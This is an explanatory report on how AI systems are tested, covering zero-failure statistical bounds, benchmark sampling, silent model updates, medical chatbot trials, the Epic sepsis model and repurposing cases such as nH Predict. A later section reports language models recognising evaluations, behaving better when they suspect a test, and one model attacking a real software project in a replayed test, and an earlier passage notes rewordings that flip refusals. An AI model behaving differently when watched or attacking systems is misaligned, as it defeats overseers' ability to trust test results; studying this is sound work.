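| Failure rate to rule out | One use | 20 uses, each bound taken alone | 20 uses, all bounds holding at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 5,980 | 11,940 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 59,900 | 119,780 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 599,120 | 1,198,240 |

Testing puts no bound on the failure rate in a use with no test cases. A model could fail every time in that use and still have a perfect test record. This is the main statistical drawback of versatility. All 3,000 cases count towards a narrow system's one use, but a general-purpose model has no complete list of uses, so its testers have to spread their cases thinly, leave uses out, or both.

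How much good results in 19 of the 20 uses count as evidence about the twentieth depends on how alike the uses are, even though they share a single model. Statisticians have methods for borrowing evidence between related groups, but these also depend on that similarity, and closely related tasks can differ more than one might expect. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules, drawn from five domains of a family doctor's ordinary work. Accuracy was lowest, at 56.0%, on the rules for prescribing certain subsidised medicines, and was higher in three of the other four domains. The smallest domain had 13 questions, so even a model that answered them all correctly could have a failure rate of about 21% there.

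### Sampling, independence and scoring

Benchmarks are rarely random samples of real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two attack suites, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from real chatbot users. By two measures of text similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The real queries came from ordinary use, so the suites may still be a fair sample of deliberate attacks. But a clean result on them doesn't bound the failure rate for ordinary customers without a further argument connecting the two. *AusClinBench* has a similar limit. Epstein states that its error ranges treat the questions as a sample of the rules that one general practitioner would choose to write about, not as a sample of clinical practice.

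Testers can partly correct for a test whose mix of cases differs from real use. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes sorting test cases into classes, estimating how often each class will occur in use, and re-weighting the results accordingly. If messages in languages other than English make up 5% of the test but 30% of the operator's real traffic, each of those results should count six times as much. Re-weighting can't help with a class that has no test cases.

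Results are not independent when test writers produce many versions of the same case. The standard correction divides the number of cases by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of cases in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of only 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The 3,000 cases then count as about 880 independent ones, and the pooled bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. Kaur calls this a first approximation, since the correction comes from formulas for variance. Gambling data has the same problem, because twelve monthly records from one customer contain less information than one record from each of twelve customers.

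Scoring errors also loosen the bound. If the markers notice only half of the failures, 3,000 cases with no recorded failures support a bound of 0.2%, not 0.1%. Epstein avoided subjective marking by requiring an exact match with an answer key, but still had to correct the key for a question on acute rheumatic fever because the listed answer didn't follow the current guideline. Testers who use a language model as the marker have to keep that model constant too. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models as essay graders, and the severity of the marking shifted in all five. Even accurate scoring doesn't establish that the task measures what matters in practice.

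Developers can unintentionally spoil a test sample by repairing each failure and rerunning the same cases until none fails. The final result then no longer comes from a random sample, so the tester needs new cases. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the possibility that developers have already calibrated a system to pass such a test. For example, a vendor could get a harm detector through a test for missed cases by setting its cut-off for flagging harm very low.

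### A proposal for statistical certification

Regulators generally require high-risk AI to be safe but don't specify a failure rate. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate that would state one, and they separate the political decision about the rate from its measurement.

In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a domain of variations, ε, within which the system must behave reliably. The variations might be changes in lighting or in the phrasing of a request. Levy and Perl compare choosing δ to setting a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility.

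In the second stage, the developer estimates the failure rate with two statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA. RoMA starts with an input that the network classifies correctly, makes many randomly altered copies of it, and records the network's highest confidence score for any wrong answer on each copy. If those scores follow a normal distribution, perhaps after a mathematical transformation, RoMA can calculate how often they would cross a set threshold. It can therefore estimate a failure rate even if none of the copies caused a failure. gRoMA repeats this for a random sample of inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin of error to get an upper bound. The system passes if that bound is no higher than δ.

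There is some evidence that RoMA's estimates are accurate. They came within 1% of the true values on collision-avoidance networks with 300 neurons, which are small enough for an exact calculation.

The case study is a car's emergency braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians. Levy and Perl borrow a limit from aviation, one failure in a billion operating hours, and divide it among three sources of interference: glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. They weight each source by how often the car will encounter it. The developer would then sample pedestrian images, simulate the interference and compute the bound.

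This worked illustration includes no test results, and the arithmetic suggests that the limit is out of reach. The margin of error comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ sampled images for a margin of one in a billion at 99% confidence, even if the network classifies them all correctly. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the inequality is very conservative. The procedure also starts from images that the network already classifies correctly, so the developer would have to count the network's ordinary mistakes separately.

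For language models, the confidence scores often fail the test for a normal distribution when the altered copies contain random typing errors. RoMA's estimate was still accurate in one comparison, at 94.44% against a true value of 94.61%, but without a normal distribution the method gives no formal guarantee. The proposed remedy is to certify a narrower domain where the assumption holds, such as replacing words with others of similar meaning, and to mark the rest as uncertified. The certificate no longer applies if real conditions move outside that domain, and a materially updated system needs a new one.

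The framework would be most useful for a system whose domain an authority can describe in advance. General-purpose models have no such domain, and Levy and Perl list governing them among the problems they leave open.

### Whether the system in use is the system tested

For a conventional program, "the same system" means the same version of the code. In *R-BED*, Srivastava (2026) defines an AI system more broadly, as the model together with its prompts, tools, permissions, data sources, safeguards and working context. Many of these can change while the model's name stays the same. Srivastava proposes labelling each piece of test evidence with the configuration it came from, the components it depends on and an expiry date, so that a change invalidates only the evidence it affects. Nobody has yet tested whether this leads to better decisions.

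*What Language Adds, and at What Cost* (2026) examined four AI systems that answer questions about pathology slides. Rewording the questions had no detectable effect on accuracy, but it changed the answers to between 8% and 23% of the items. A hospital that rewrote its prompt might therefore see the same overall score but get different answers for some patients. Stronger models seem more consistent. *Medical Context Distorts Decisions in Clinical Vision Language Models* (2026) measured agreement across differently worded prompts, with 1 as perfect agreement. GPT-5 scored 0.947 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.964, though both models have since been superseded. Two weaker models, LLaVA 1.5 and Janus-Pro, often changed their predictions.

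Refusals can be less stable than diagnoses. Levy and Perl cite research by Stanovsky and colleagues (2025) in which small changes in syntax made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5–20% of the time. An operator can fix the wording of its own instructions, but customers choose their own words, so a tester has to sample different wordings as part of the population.

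**Random outputs.** A language model usually picks each word, or part of a word, at random from a weighted list. Setting the "temperature" to zero makes it always pick the most likely option, but the same prompt can still produce different answers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) explains that providers process several customers' requests together and on different machines, which slightly changes the calculations.

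Randomness doesn't invalidate the bound, because p can be an average over random outputs as well as over cases, but it does affect how a tester should count. In an example from Kaur, Anthropic sampled five responses from Claude 2, one of its early models, to each of 328 prompts. For four of the prompts, it found a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a failure rate per prompt of between 0.33% and 3.09%. But users receive single responses, and the published figures don't give the failure rate for those. The 1,640 responses also can't be counted as 1,640 independent cases.

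**Connected tools.** Epstein asked each question twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. Of the 791 cases with at least one wrong answer, 684 (86%) were wrong only without the text, when the model had to rely on memory. A product that looks up the rules could therefore do far better than the model alone, and could get much worse if the lookup broke. Epstein supplied the right passage each time, but a real search tool won't always find it.

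In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) says they also found that the same version gave a different answer 2.8% and 7.0% of the time when asked again, so part of the difference between any two test runs is noise. Because the versions they compared were openly labelled as different, their study is evidence about upgrades, not about hidden changes.

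A later study comes closer to showing a hidden change. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared its October tests of ChatGPT-5, run through the developer interface, with another group's results from mid-August. The balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. ChatGPT-4o's results were about the same in both months, so a difference in testing method is a less likely explanation.

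Chauvin and colleagues measured how often such changes occur. Every hour for more than four months, they sent the letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a particular model served by a particular provider, and recorded the probabilities that the model assigned to the first word or word fragment of its reply. They identified 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which anyone can download but customers often rent from a hosting company. They found none at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. The method can't distinguish a new model from new server software or show whether the answers got better or worse. Most providers they contacted didn't reply or wouldn't discuss the changes, though one hosting company, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

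Consumer chatbots can also stay fairly steady for weeks. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) followed several of them for 25 days and found that day-to-day differences grew little after the first day. The exception was Mistral's chatbot, mostly because of a single mid-month change to its system.

An update that improves a model on average can still break cases that used to work. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small open-weight models. On one set of programming tasks, the older models had solved between 43 and 125 of the problems analyzed, and each newer model failed between 10 and 17 of those its predecessor had solved. Updates to larger models may break fewer cases. Still, an operator can't assume that its validation of the old model holds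 for the new one just because the new one has a higher benchmark score.

Outsiders can do little to check which version of a model they are using. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) reviewed nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine offered dated or numbered versions, but only Anthropic named the exact version it had evaluated for safety, and none let outsiders verify that they were using the evaluated version. Some model names are also designed to be reused for new releases. DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. Checkable versions are technically possible. The hosting company Replicate identifies each deployment by a code calculated from its contents, so a tester can later confirm that nothing in it has changed.

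### What a restricted task restores

Much of this uncertainty comes from leaving the task and the settings open. Mock and colleagues advise testing the application instead of the model, which lets an operator hold many of these constant. For the harm detector, the operator could specify a monthly table of account figures as the only input, a single unchanging instruction, a number from 0 to 100 as the only output, and a dated version of the model. The operator could then score 3,000 randomly chosen past customers and compare the scores with a reliable record of who was coming to harm. The result would apply to similar customers, whatever else the model can do.

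This is a strong reply for a single use, and it addresses the 20-use problem by testing one use properly. Its weaknesses are practical. Adding customers' messages to the input would make the range of inputs open-ended again. The operator must also prevent staff from editing the instruction and notice when its own customers change.

Operators need to repeat tests when a model is updated. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of important cases and rerunning it whenever the model, the prompts or a major part of the document collection changes. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes blocking an update until it passes such checks, which requires the operator to control when it adopts the update. A small set of cases can catch large or familiar faults, but it can't show that rare faults are still rare. An operator that had shown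 a failure rate below 0.1% would need to run the new version on about 3,000 cases without a failure to show it again, unless it had other reasons to believe the update didn't affect the task.

An operator can't keep a rented model version indefinitely. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's hosting service listed it until 10 September, according to Abraham and Bucknall. A customer could have gained 143 days by switching to Amazon, but would have had to check whether Amazon used different filters or settings. An operator that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can keep the same version for as long as it likes, but has to maintain the hardware and software.

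## Whether a test score predicts performance in real use

A tester with enough well-chosen cases can measure a system's score precisely and still learn little about how well it will do its job. The test may measure something other than what the tester wanted to know, or it may measure the right thing but with different people or in a different setting from those in real use.

A test has construct validity if it measures what it claims to measure. Medical exam questions can lack it because they typically give the patient's age, symptoms, history and test results in one paragraph and ask for the diagnosis, whereas in a consultation the doctor has to get much of this information from the patient. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor reached after reading the referral letter and taking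 the history matched the one finally accepted. An exam question that supplies the history therefore leaves much of the diagnostic work untested.

A result has external validity if it also holds for other people, places and times. Suppose researchers find that a chatbot does well in real consultations at one city clinic. They have measured the right thing, but the result may not hold in a rural practice whose patients are older, have different illnesses and describe them differently. In the gambling case, a detector that predicts self-exclusion lacks construct validity as a test for harm. A detector that researchers checked against clinical interviews with sports bettors has better construct validity, but might still fail on people who play online slots.

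In *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity*, Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2025) explain why exam scores can mislead when a model takes the exam. Examiners have refined licensing exams over decades by observing people, and a person who passes usually has other abilities that the exam doesn't test. Nobody has shown that the same is true of a language model. Alaa and colleagues propose checking this by comparing a model's accuracy on exam cases with its accuracy on similar cases in hospital records. They found that 60% of the 100 most-cited papers on medical language models relied on benchmarks built from exams.

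The problem extends beyond medicine. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, and only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity.

### A trial with members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a chatbot's medical knowledge reaches the person using it. The researchers recruited 1,298 UK adults online between August and October 2024 and balanced the groups to resemble the national population.

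Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about conditions such as gallstones, pneumonia and subarachnoid haemorrhage (bleeding around the brain). They revised each scenario until they agreed on the right level of care, using a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who didn't know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions.

Participants imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose a level of care and named the conditions behind their choice, and the researchers counted the named conditions as correct if at least one was on the doctors' list. The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot running GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group used their normal sources, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the NHS website. Each participant completed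 up to two scenarios, giving 600 responses per group.

The researchers also gave each model the full scenarios and the same questions, with no human involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
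| Model alone chose the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right level of care | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

Chatbot users chose the right level of care about as often as the control group, but the control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

Information was lost both from participants to models and from models to participants. In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, the participant left important details out of the first message, and only seven of these participants added more later. The models also responded inconsistently to similar messages. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage in nearly the same words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. When a model suggested the right condition, the participant often didn't choose it. The models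 suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, so their lists were only slightly more accurate than the models' suggestions.

Bean and colleagues then found that two tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. First, they scored the models on 236 exam questions about the same conditions. The scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did with the same model and scenario, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people, and their results for a given scenario were unrelated to those of the people who had tried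 it.

Because the researchers assigned participants at random, the trial is strong evidence about these three models and these scenarios, but it is weaker evidence about people who are actually ill. Participants earned £2.25 for imagining symptoms, and a frightened person might describe real ones more or less fully. Ethan Goh, who leads an AI evaluation network at Stanford, makes a similar point about invented scenarios in The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026). The models are also well out of date. On their own, they identified the right level of care only 56.3% of the time on average, so some of the participants' mistakes may have started with the model.

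### What newer studies add

Several newer studies are relevant to the result, though none repeats the trial's design. In *SymptomAI*, Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tried to get better information from the patient. Through the Fitbit app, 13,917 people each described their own symptoms to one of five chatbots built on Google's Gemini models. One chatbot was instructed only to stick to health topics, and it let the user lead. The other four interviewed the user, asking either the standard questions medical students learn or questions the model chose.

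1,228 participants reported a diagnosis from a health professional. The researchers counted a chatbot as correct if its five most likely diagnoses included that one. The four interviewing chatbots were on average about 28% more accurate than the one that let the user lead. Chatbots that asked standard questions were right 77.5% of the time and those that chose their own were right 72.1% of the time, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also checked whether the results held for 1,509 people from a general US panel, who had a noticeably different mix of illnesses. Accuracy was 72.6% in that group, compared with 77.7% in the main study.

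So a developer can recover much of the information users leave out by making the chatbot ask for it. But Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list of diagnoses, whereas the earlier trial scored what the participant concluded. Their study doesn't show whether people picked the right diagnosis from the list or went to the right place for care, and it had no comparison group without AI.

*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) describes a trial in which Google offered 5,960 US adults either a minimally instructed chatbot or one of two structured assistants that helped them prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the structured assistants' conversations more comprehensive than the chatbot's and about equally safe, and their users more often reported feeling prepared. The study has a construct validity problem, because patients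 who feel prepared may not have better appointments.

Poor construct validity can also make a model look worse than it is. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenAI's consumer health product on written cases. The product recommended less urgent care than was needed in 51.6% of clear emergencies. According to *CARE-Bench* (2026), it also recommended more urgent care than was needed in 64.8% of the cases that people could have managed at home.

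The test required ChatGPT Health to choose one of four letters and did not let it ask questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, traced the 51.6% failure rate to 33 of 64 answers about four case descriptions. These covered asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, and 28 of the 33 failures were about asthma. The researchers then gave the same four cases to six newer models in several formats. Under-triage was 16.7% with the original prompt, 20.8% when the case was in a patient's words but the model had to reply with a letter, and 50.0% when the case was in a patient's words and the model could answer freely.

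In every free-text answer counted as a failure, the model had told the patient to get medical help the same day. Often it added a condition, such as going to the emergency department if a glucose reading was high. The scoring scale had no category for this, so the markers recorded it as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". A clinician who reviewed the answers disagreed with the benchmark's answer key on some of the disputed cases.

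The multiple-choice format could also cause failures that did not occur in free answers. On a different asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 25 of its free answers but picked the matching letter in only 4 of 25 attempts.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't test ChatGPT Health itself, so they haven't shown that its advice is safe. They also couldn't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in the scoring, because each format produced a new answer. Their results still show that a single failure rate from a test of this kind is a poor estimate of what happens to patients. They recommend letting the model ask its questions and giving it scripted replies before scoring its advice.

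Newer models have also improved when tested alone. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 gave an acceptable triage level in 88.7% of its answers to respiratory questions, though it under-triaged four of 50 high-risk ones. This doesn't show whether its users would do better than those in the 2024 trial, since Llama 3 alone named a relevant condition 99.2% of the time. Readers often can't tell which model a result describes. In *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies*, Huo, Boyle and colleagues (2025) reviewed 137 studies and found only one that fully described the version tested.

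### The argument against testing a model apart from its use

Wang and colleagues argue that a narrow system is testable because its developer trains it to predict a particular outcome from a defined set of inputs. An evaluator can check its predictions against data with known outcomes, and a second evaluator with the same data can repeat the test.

A general-purpose model has no single outcome that a test score should predict, and its results also depend on the instructions, further training and connected tools that another company will choose later. For example, Fraile Navarro and colleagues got their two highest triage scores, 90.0% and 88.3%, when they added an instruction to reason like a frontline clinician, although these scores came from a single run.

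Whether an answer hurts someone depends on who reads it, what they already believe, what they do next and whether anyone checks. Wang and colleagues call leaving these factors out of an evaluation a "framing trap", and they think evaluators who test a model without its application can hardly avoid it. Some harms arise only from the combination of model and application, so testing the model alone can't reveal them. California's S.B. 1047, which was vetoed, would have required developers to assess before release whether a model could cause or enable critical harm. Wang and colleagues think such an assessment could misjudge where and how harm arises.

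The trial with members of the public directly shows that a test score can fail to predict performance in real use. The models could produce the right answers, but failures arose in their conversations with participants. Neither the exam results nor the tests with simulated patients had predicted which scenarios would go badly.

The study shows that a good score for the model alone isn't enough to establish that people will benefit, but the full argument needs more than this. All three models named a relevant condition more than 90% of the time on their own, so the study doesn't show that the score is worthless. If the researchers had included a model that did so only 10% of the time, its score would probably have predicted its users' results quite well.

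### The case for testing the model itself

Testing a model on written cases is useful for ruling it out. If a model can't identify a subarachnoid haemorrhage from a full written description, a worried person typing fragments on a phone is unlikely to get the right answer from it. Running the written cases takes little time or money, while a trial with 1,298 people takes months, so it makes sense to use the written cases to decide which models to trial.

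A model's score on one task also partly predicts its performance on others. EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* summarises a comparison of those three general models with two clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. All three models did better than both products on licensing exam questions, realistic healthcare scenarios and real queries from physicians. The exam scores were less useful for predicting which model would do best or how large the gaps would be. Gemini led the exam with 97.4%, but GPT led the realistic scenarios with 88.0% to Gemini's 79.3%. OpenEvidence scored 89.6% on the exam and 62.6% on the scenarios.

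A second reason is that a fault in a widely used model can appear in every product built on it. Barrett and colleagues advise developers to look for correlated failures, errors that occur together in several high-stakes fields because the systems share a model. Suppose a model confuses two drugs with similar names. A hospital, a pharmacy chain and an insurer might each discover the fault after an injury, or the developer could find it once for all of them. Unlike its customers, the developer also has access to the model's training data and inner workings.

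The case for relying on capability tests is strongest for deliberate misuse. A member of the public may get much less out of a chatbot than it can offer, but a skilled and persistent attacker will try hundreds of phrasings and get much closer to its limit. A tester who wants to know whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon therefore mostly needs to know what it can do when an expert uses it. Waiting to see how people use the model would also be reckless, because a developer can't recall a model that anyone can download.

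Wang and colleagues accept part of this. They would allow rules based on a model's technical properties as a last resort, if regulating uses is impractical, the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the harms. Their examples include catastrophic risks such as engineered pandemics. So the disagreement is mostly about what a test should measure. Testing the model is a reasonable way to find out what it could contribute to a disaster, but a hospital that wants to know whether a product will help patients has to test it with patients or staff.

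### Narrow models fail too

Narrow systems may be less dependable than this makes them sound. The best-known example is a sepsis alarm from Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of US hospitals used Epic's model to warn staff about patients likely to develop it. The model had one task, a fixed list of inputs and a number as its output.

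In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. In Michigan it was 0.63, about halfway between guessing (0.5) and the lower end of Epic's range. The model raised an alert in 18% of stays but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients who developed sepsis (67%). About one in eight patients it flagged had sepsis.

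Part of the problem was external validity, because the patients and care practices differed from those the model was developed on. Construct validity was also in doubt. Epic and the Michigan team defined the onset of sepsis differently, and the model's inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors often write because they already suspect an infection. An alarm that relies on those orders may be detecting the doctor's suspicion. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the model's predictions were little better than guessing when limited to those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture.

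The news site STAT reported in 2022 that Epic had overhauled the model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of sepsis and relying less on antibiotic orders. Epic also began recommending that each hospital train the model on its own patients before using it. The 2021 figures therefore don't show how the current version performs, but the episode shows that a narrow task doesn't guarantee either kind of validity.

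The Epic case also shows an advantage of narrow systems. The Michigan researchers could repeat Epic's measurement on their own patients and compare their result, 0.63, with Epic's 0.76, because they had a specific outcome to check and records of whether it had occurred. Epic could then change the definition, the inputs and the training data, and any hospital could measure whether the changes had helped.

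### Models that recognise a test

External validity depends on a system behaving the same way whether or not someone is testing it. That was a safe assumption for the sepsis model, which applies a formula to the numbers it receives, but it is less safe for language models, which can pick up signs that a conversation is artificial. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, achieved an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

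Reports from 2026 suggest that test recognition is becoming more common among AI models. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the UK AI Security Institute replayed a test in which one of Anthropic's models had attacked a real software project. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in November 2026, describes more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor had shown.

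The lower rate of attacks in the replay could mean that the newer models are better behaved, or that they behave better when they suspect a test. A larger sample doesn't help. If a customer-service model never offers a bonus in 3,000 obviously artificial conversations about giving up gambling, the rule of three supports a low failure rate only for conversations that look artificial. The operator can reduce the problem by building its test from real past messages, including their typing errors and irrelevant complaints, and by running the model on live messages without sending its replies.

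Whether it matters that a model can recognise a test depends on the job. Fraile Navarro and colleagues mention recognition as one reason exam-style prompts might distort triage results, but they didn't measure it. A model has no obvious reason to diagnose gallstones differently in a test. The concern is greater for tests of whether a model will break a rule, deceive someone or misuse its access, because a model that recognises the test may also infer which answer the tester hopes to see.

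### Differences of degree and of kind

Wang and colleagues want to distinguish the ways general-purpose models differ from narrow ones in kind from the ways they differ only in degree. Most of the difficulties in this section are differences of degree. The sepsis model lost accuracy at a new hospital, as a chatbot may with new patients. People also use narrow tools badly. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists with an AI assistant read chest X-rays no better than without it, and worse than the AI alone. Chatbots make this problem worse because the user also writes the input, but the remedy is still to test the tool together with the people who will use it.

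A test score can be checked against real outcomes only after someone has chosen a specific use to measure. A hospital that doubts a sepsis alarm can count the patients who developed sepsis, because the alarm has one use. A company that offers an open-ended chatbot must first pick one of the chatbot's uses, and the result for that use may not hold for others. This difference largely disappears when an operator restricts the model to one fixed job, such as scoring a monthly table of account figures.

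If a model can recognize a test, that is also a difference in kind between testing and real use, and restricting the task doesn't necessarily remove it. This matters little for the monthly table, because a test table can be identical to a real one, but it matters more for an assistant that chats with customers. The operator has to invent some of the rare and dangerous conversations it most wants to test, and the model may recognize them as invented.

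## Repurposing: how a validated model comes to serve another aim

Even a test with real patients only shows how well a model serves the aim its testers had in mind. Repurposing means using the model, its scores or what it has learned for a different aim. The aim includes the decision people use a prediction to make. Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will return within thirty days of going home, so that a nurse can visit them. If managers start using the predictions to refuse some patients a place in a rehabilitation programme, they have repurposed the model, although it still predicts the same thing.

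### Drift, malfunction, off-label use and malicious misuse

With drift, the aim stays the same but the inputs change, or their relation to outcomes does. The hospital still wants to know whom the nurse should visit, but its patients have grown older and last year's tests of the model no longer hold. *Towards Regulatable AI Systems* (Shen, Tao and colleagues, 2023) also counts a change in the objective as a kind of shift, and in that case drift and repurposing overlap. For example, a hospital might forecast patients' length of stay to plan its beds, and ward managers might gradually start to treat the forecast discharge date as a deadline, without anyone deciding to change the tool's purpose. Actual stays would then move towards the forecasts, so the tool would appear to become more accurate, and next year's training data would partly reflect the managers' deadline.

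A malfunctioning model does its intended job badly. SmarterArticles' *The Third Listener* (2026) describes a mock consultation in which a clinician suggested a thumb splint but then chose a wrist brace. The AI scribe, software that listens to consultations and writes the notes, recorded that the thumb splint had been applied. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, reports similar errors that Healthwatch England found in real use. A note that records "probable asthma" when the doctor only mentioned wheezing is harder to classify. It is a mistake if the doctor wants a faithful record, but if the doctor finds the suggestion helpful and starts looking for others like it, the scribe has acquired a second use.

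In off-label use, a professional knowingly uses an approved product outside its approval for a patient in their care, which American doctors are allowed to do. As with other repurposing, there is a gap in the evidence for the new use, but an identifiable person with a duty to the patient has chosen to accept it. For example, a radiologist might run an X-ray tool approved for adults on a fifteen-year-old. If the hospital then sets the tool to run on every child, radiologists no longer make that choice for each patient, and the hospital has in effect given the tool a new purpose.

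Repurposing, unlike malicious misuse, does not require an intent to harm. A life insurer that bought the hospital's readmission scores and used them to turn down applicants would be trying to avoid losses. The patients would still be worse off because of a score meant to get them a nurse's visit. Whether this counts as misuse depends on the law and on what the patients agreed to.

### Four ways to change the aim

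A model or its scores can come to serve a new aim in four ways, which differ in how much technical work they take and where an investigator would have to look.

| Route | What changes | What it costs | Where it leaves a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| New decision | What people do with the score | Access to the scores | Access records, staff instructions, effects on people |
| Reversed objective | Whether a system seeks or avoids some property | Control of the objective, computing time | Settings, run logs, outputs |
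| Retraining | Some of the model's weights and the meaning of its output | The model's weights, labelled examples, computing time | Training records, dataset, new model file |
| New instruction | The text given to a general-purpose model | A few minutes | Prompt history, if anyone keeps it |

### The same score, a different decision

When only the decision changes, the model's output stays the same and its accuracy figures remain true, but the cut-off may be badly wrong for the new decision.

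Let p be the probability that a patient will return to hospital, b the benefit of acting if they would have returned, and c the harm of acting if they would not. Acting does more good than harm on average when

p · b > (1 − p) · c

which is the same as

p > c / (b + c)

An unnecessary home visit wastes an hour, while a useful one may save a week in hospital. If the benefit of a useful visit is nine times the loss from an unnecessary one, the nurse should visit everyone whose risk of returning to hospital is above 10%. The balance reverses when managers use the model to refuse rehabilitation places, because refusing someone who would have done well does much more harm than a correct refusal saves. If the harm is nine times the saving, managers should refuse only people with a risk above 90%. If they used the nurse's list instead, they would refuse patients with a risk just over 10%, about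 nine in ten of whom would not have returned. Managers would also need the model's probabilities to be accurate around 90%, which a test designed for home visits may never have checked.

A prediction can also be fair for one decision and biased for another. Shen and colleagues give the example of healthcare algorithms that predict patients' costs without bias, but whose predictions are then used to measure how ill patients are. Minority groups with less access to care spend less on it, so patients from those groups can look healthier than they are. The predictions may be good for setting a budget, but using them to decide who needs help introduces a bias that a test of how well they predict costs wouldn't reveal.

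### The nH Predict litigation

A lawsuit in Minnesota alleges a change of this kind. The tool, nH Predict, comes from naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth. naviHealth manages care for members of Medicare Advantage plans, through which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the public programme mainly for older people. When a patient goes from hospital to a skilled nursing facility, the tool uses the records of earlier patients to estimate how long the patient will stay, how much function they will regain and what help they will need afterwards.

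The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth used these forecasts in place of doctors to end coverage. The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022 at age 91. In the summary *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*, Potter (2026), a critic of the insurance industry, writes that UnitedHealth covered about 19 days of Lokken's rehabilitation. His family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

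UnitedHealth Group denies the allegation. According to its *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the tool helps staff plan a safe discharge, for instance by arranging home care in time. Care coordinators, mostly nurses and therapists, can approve coverage, but only physicians can deny it. The company says that these physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

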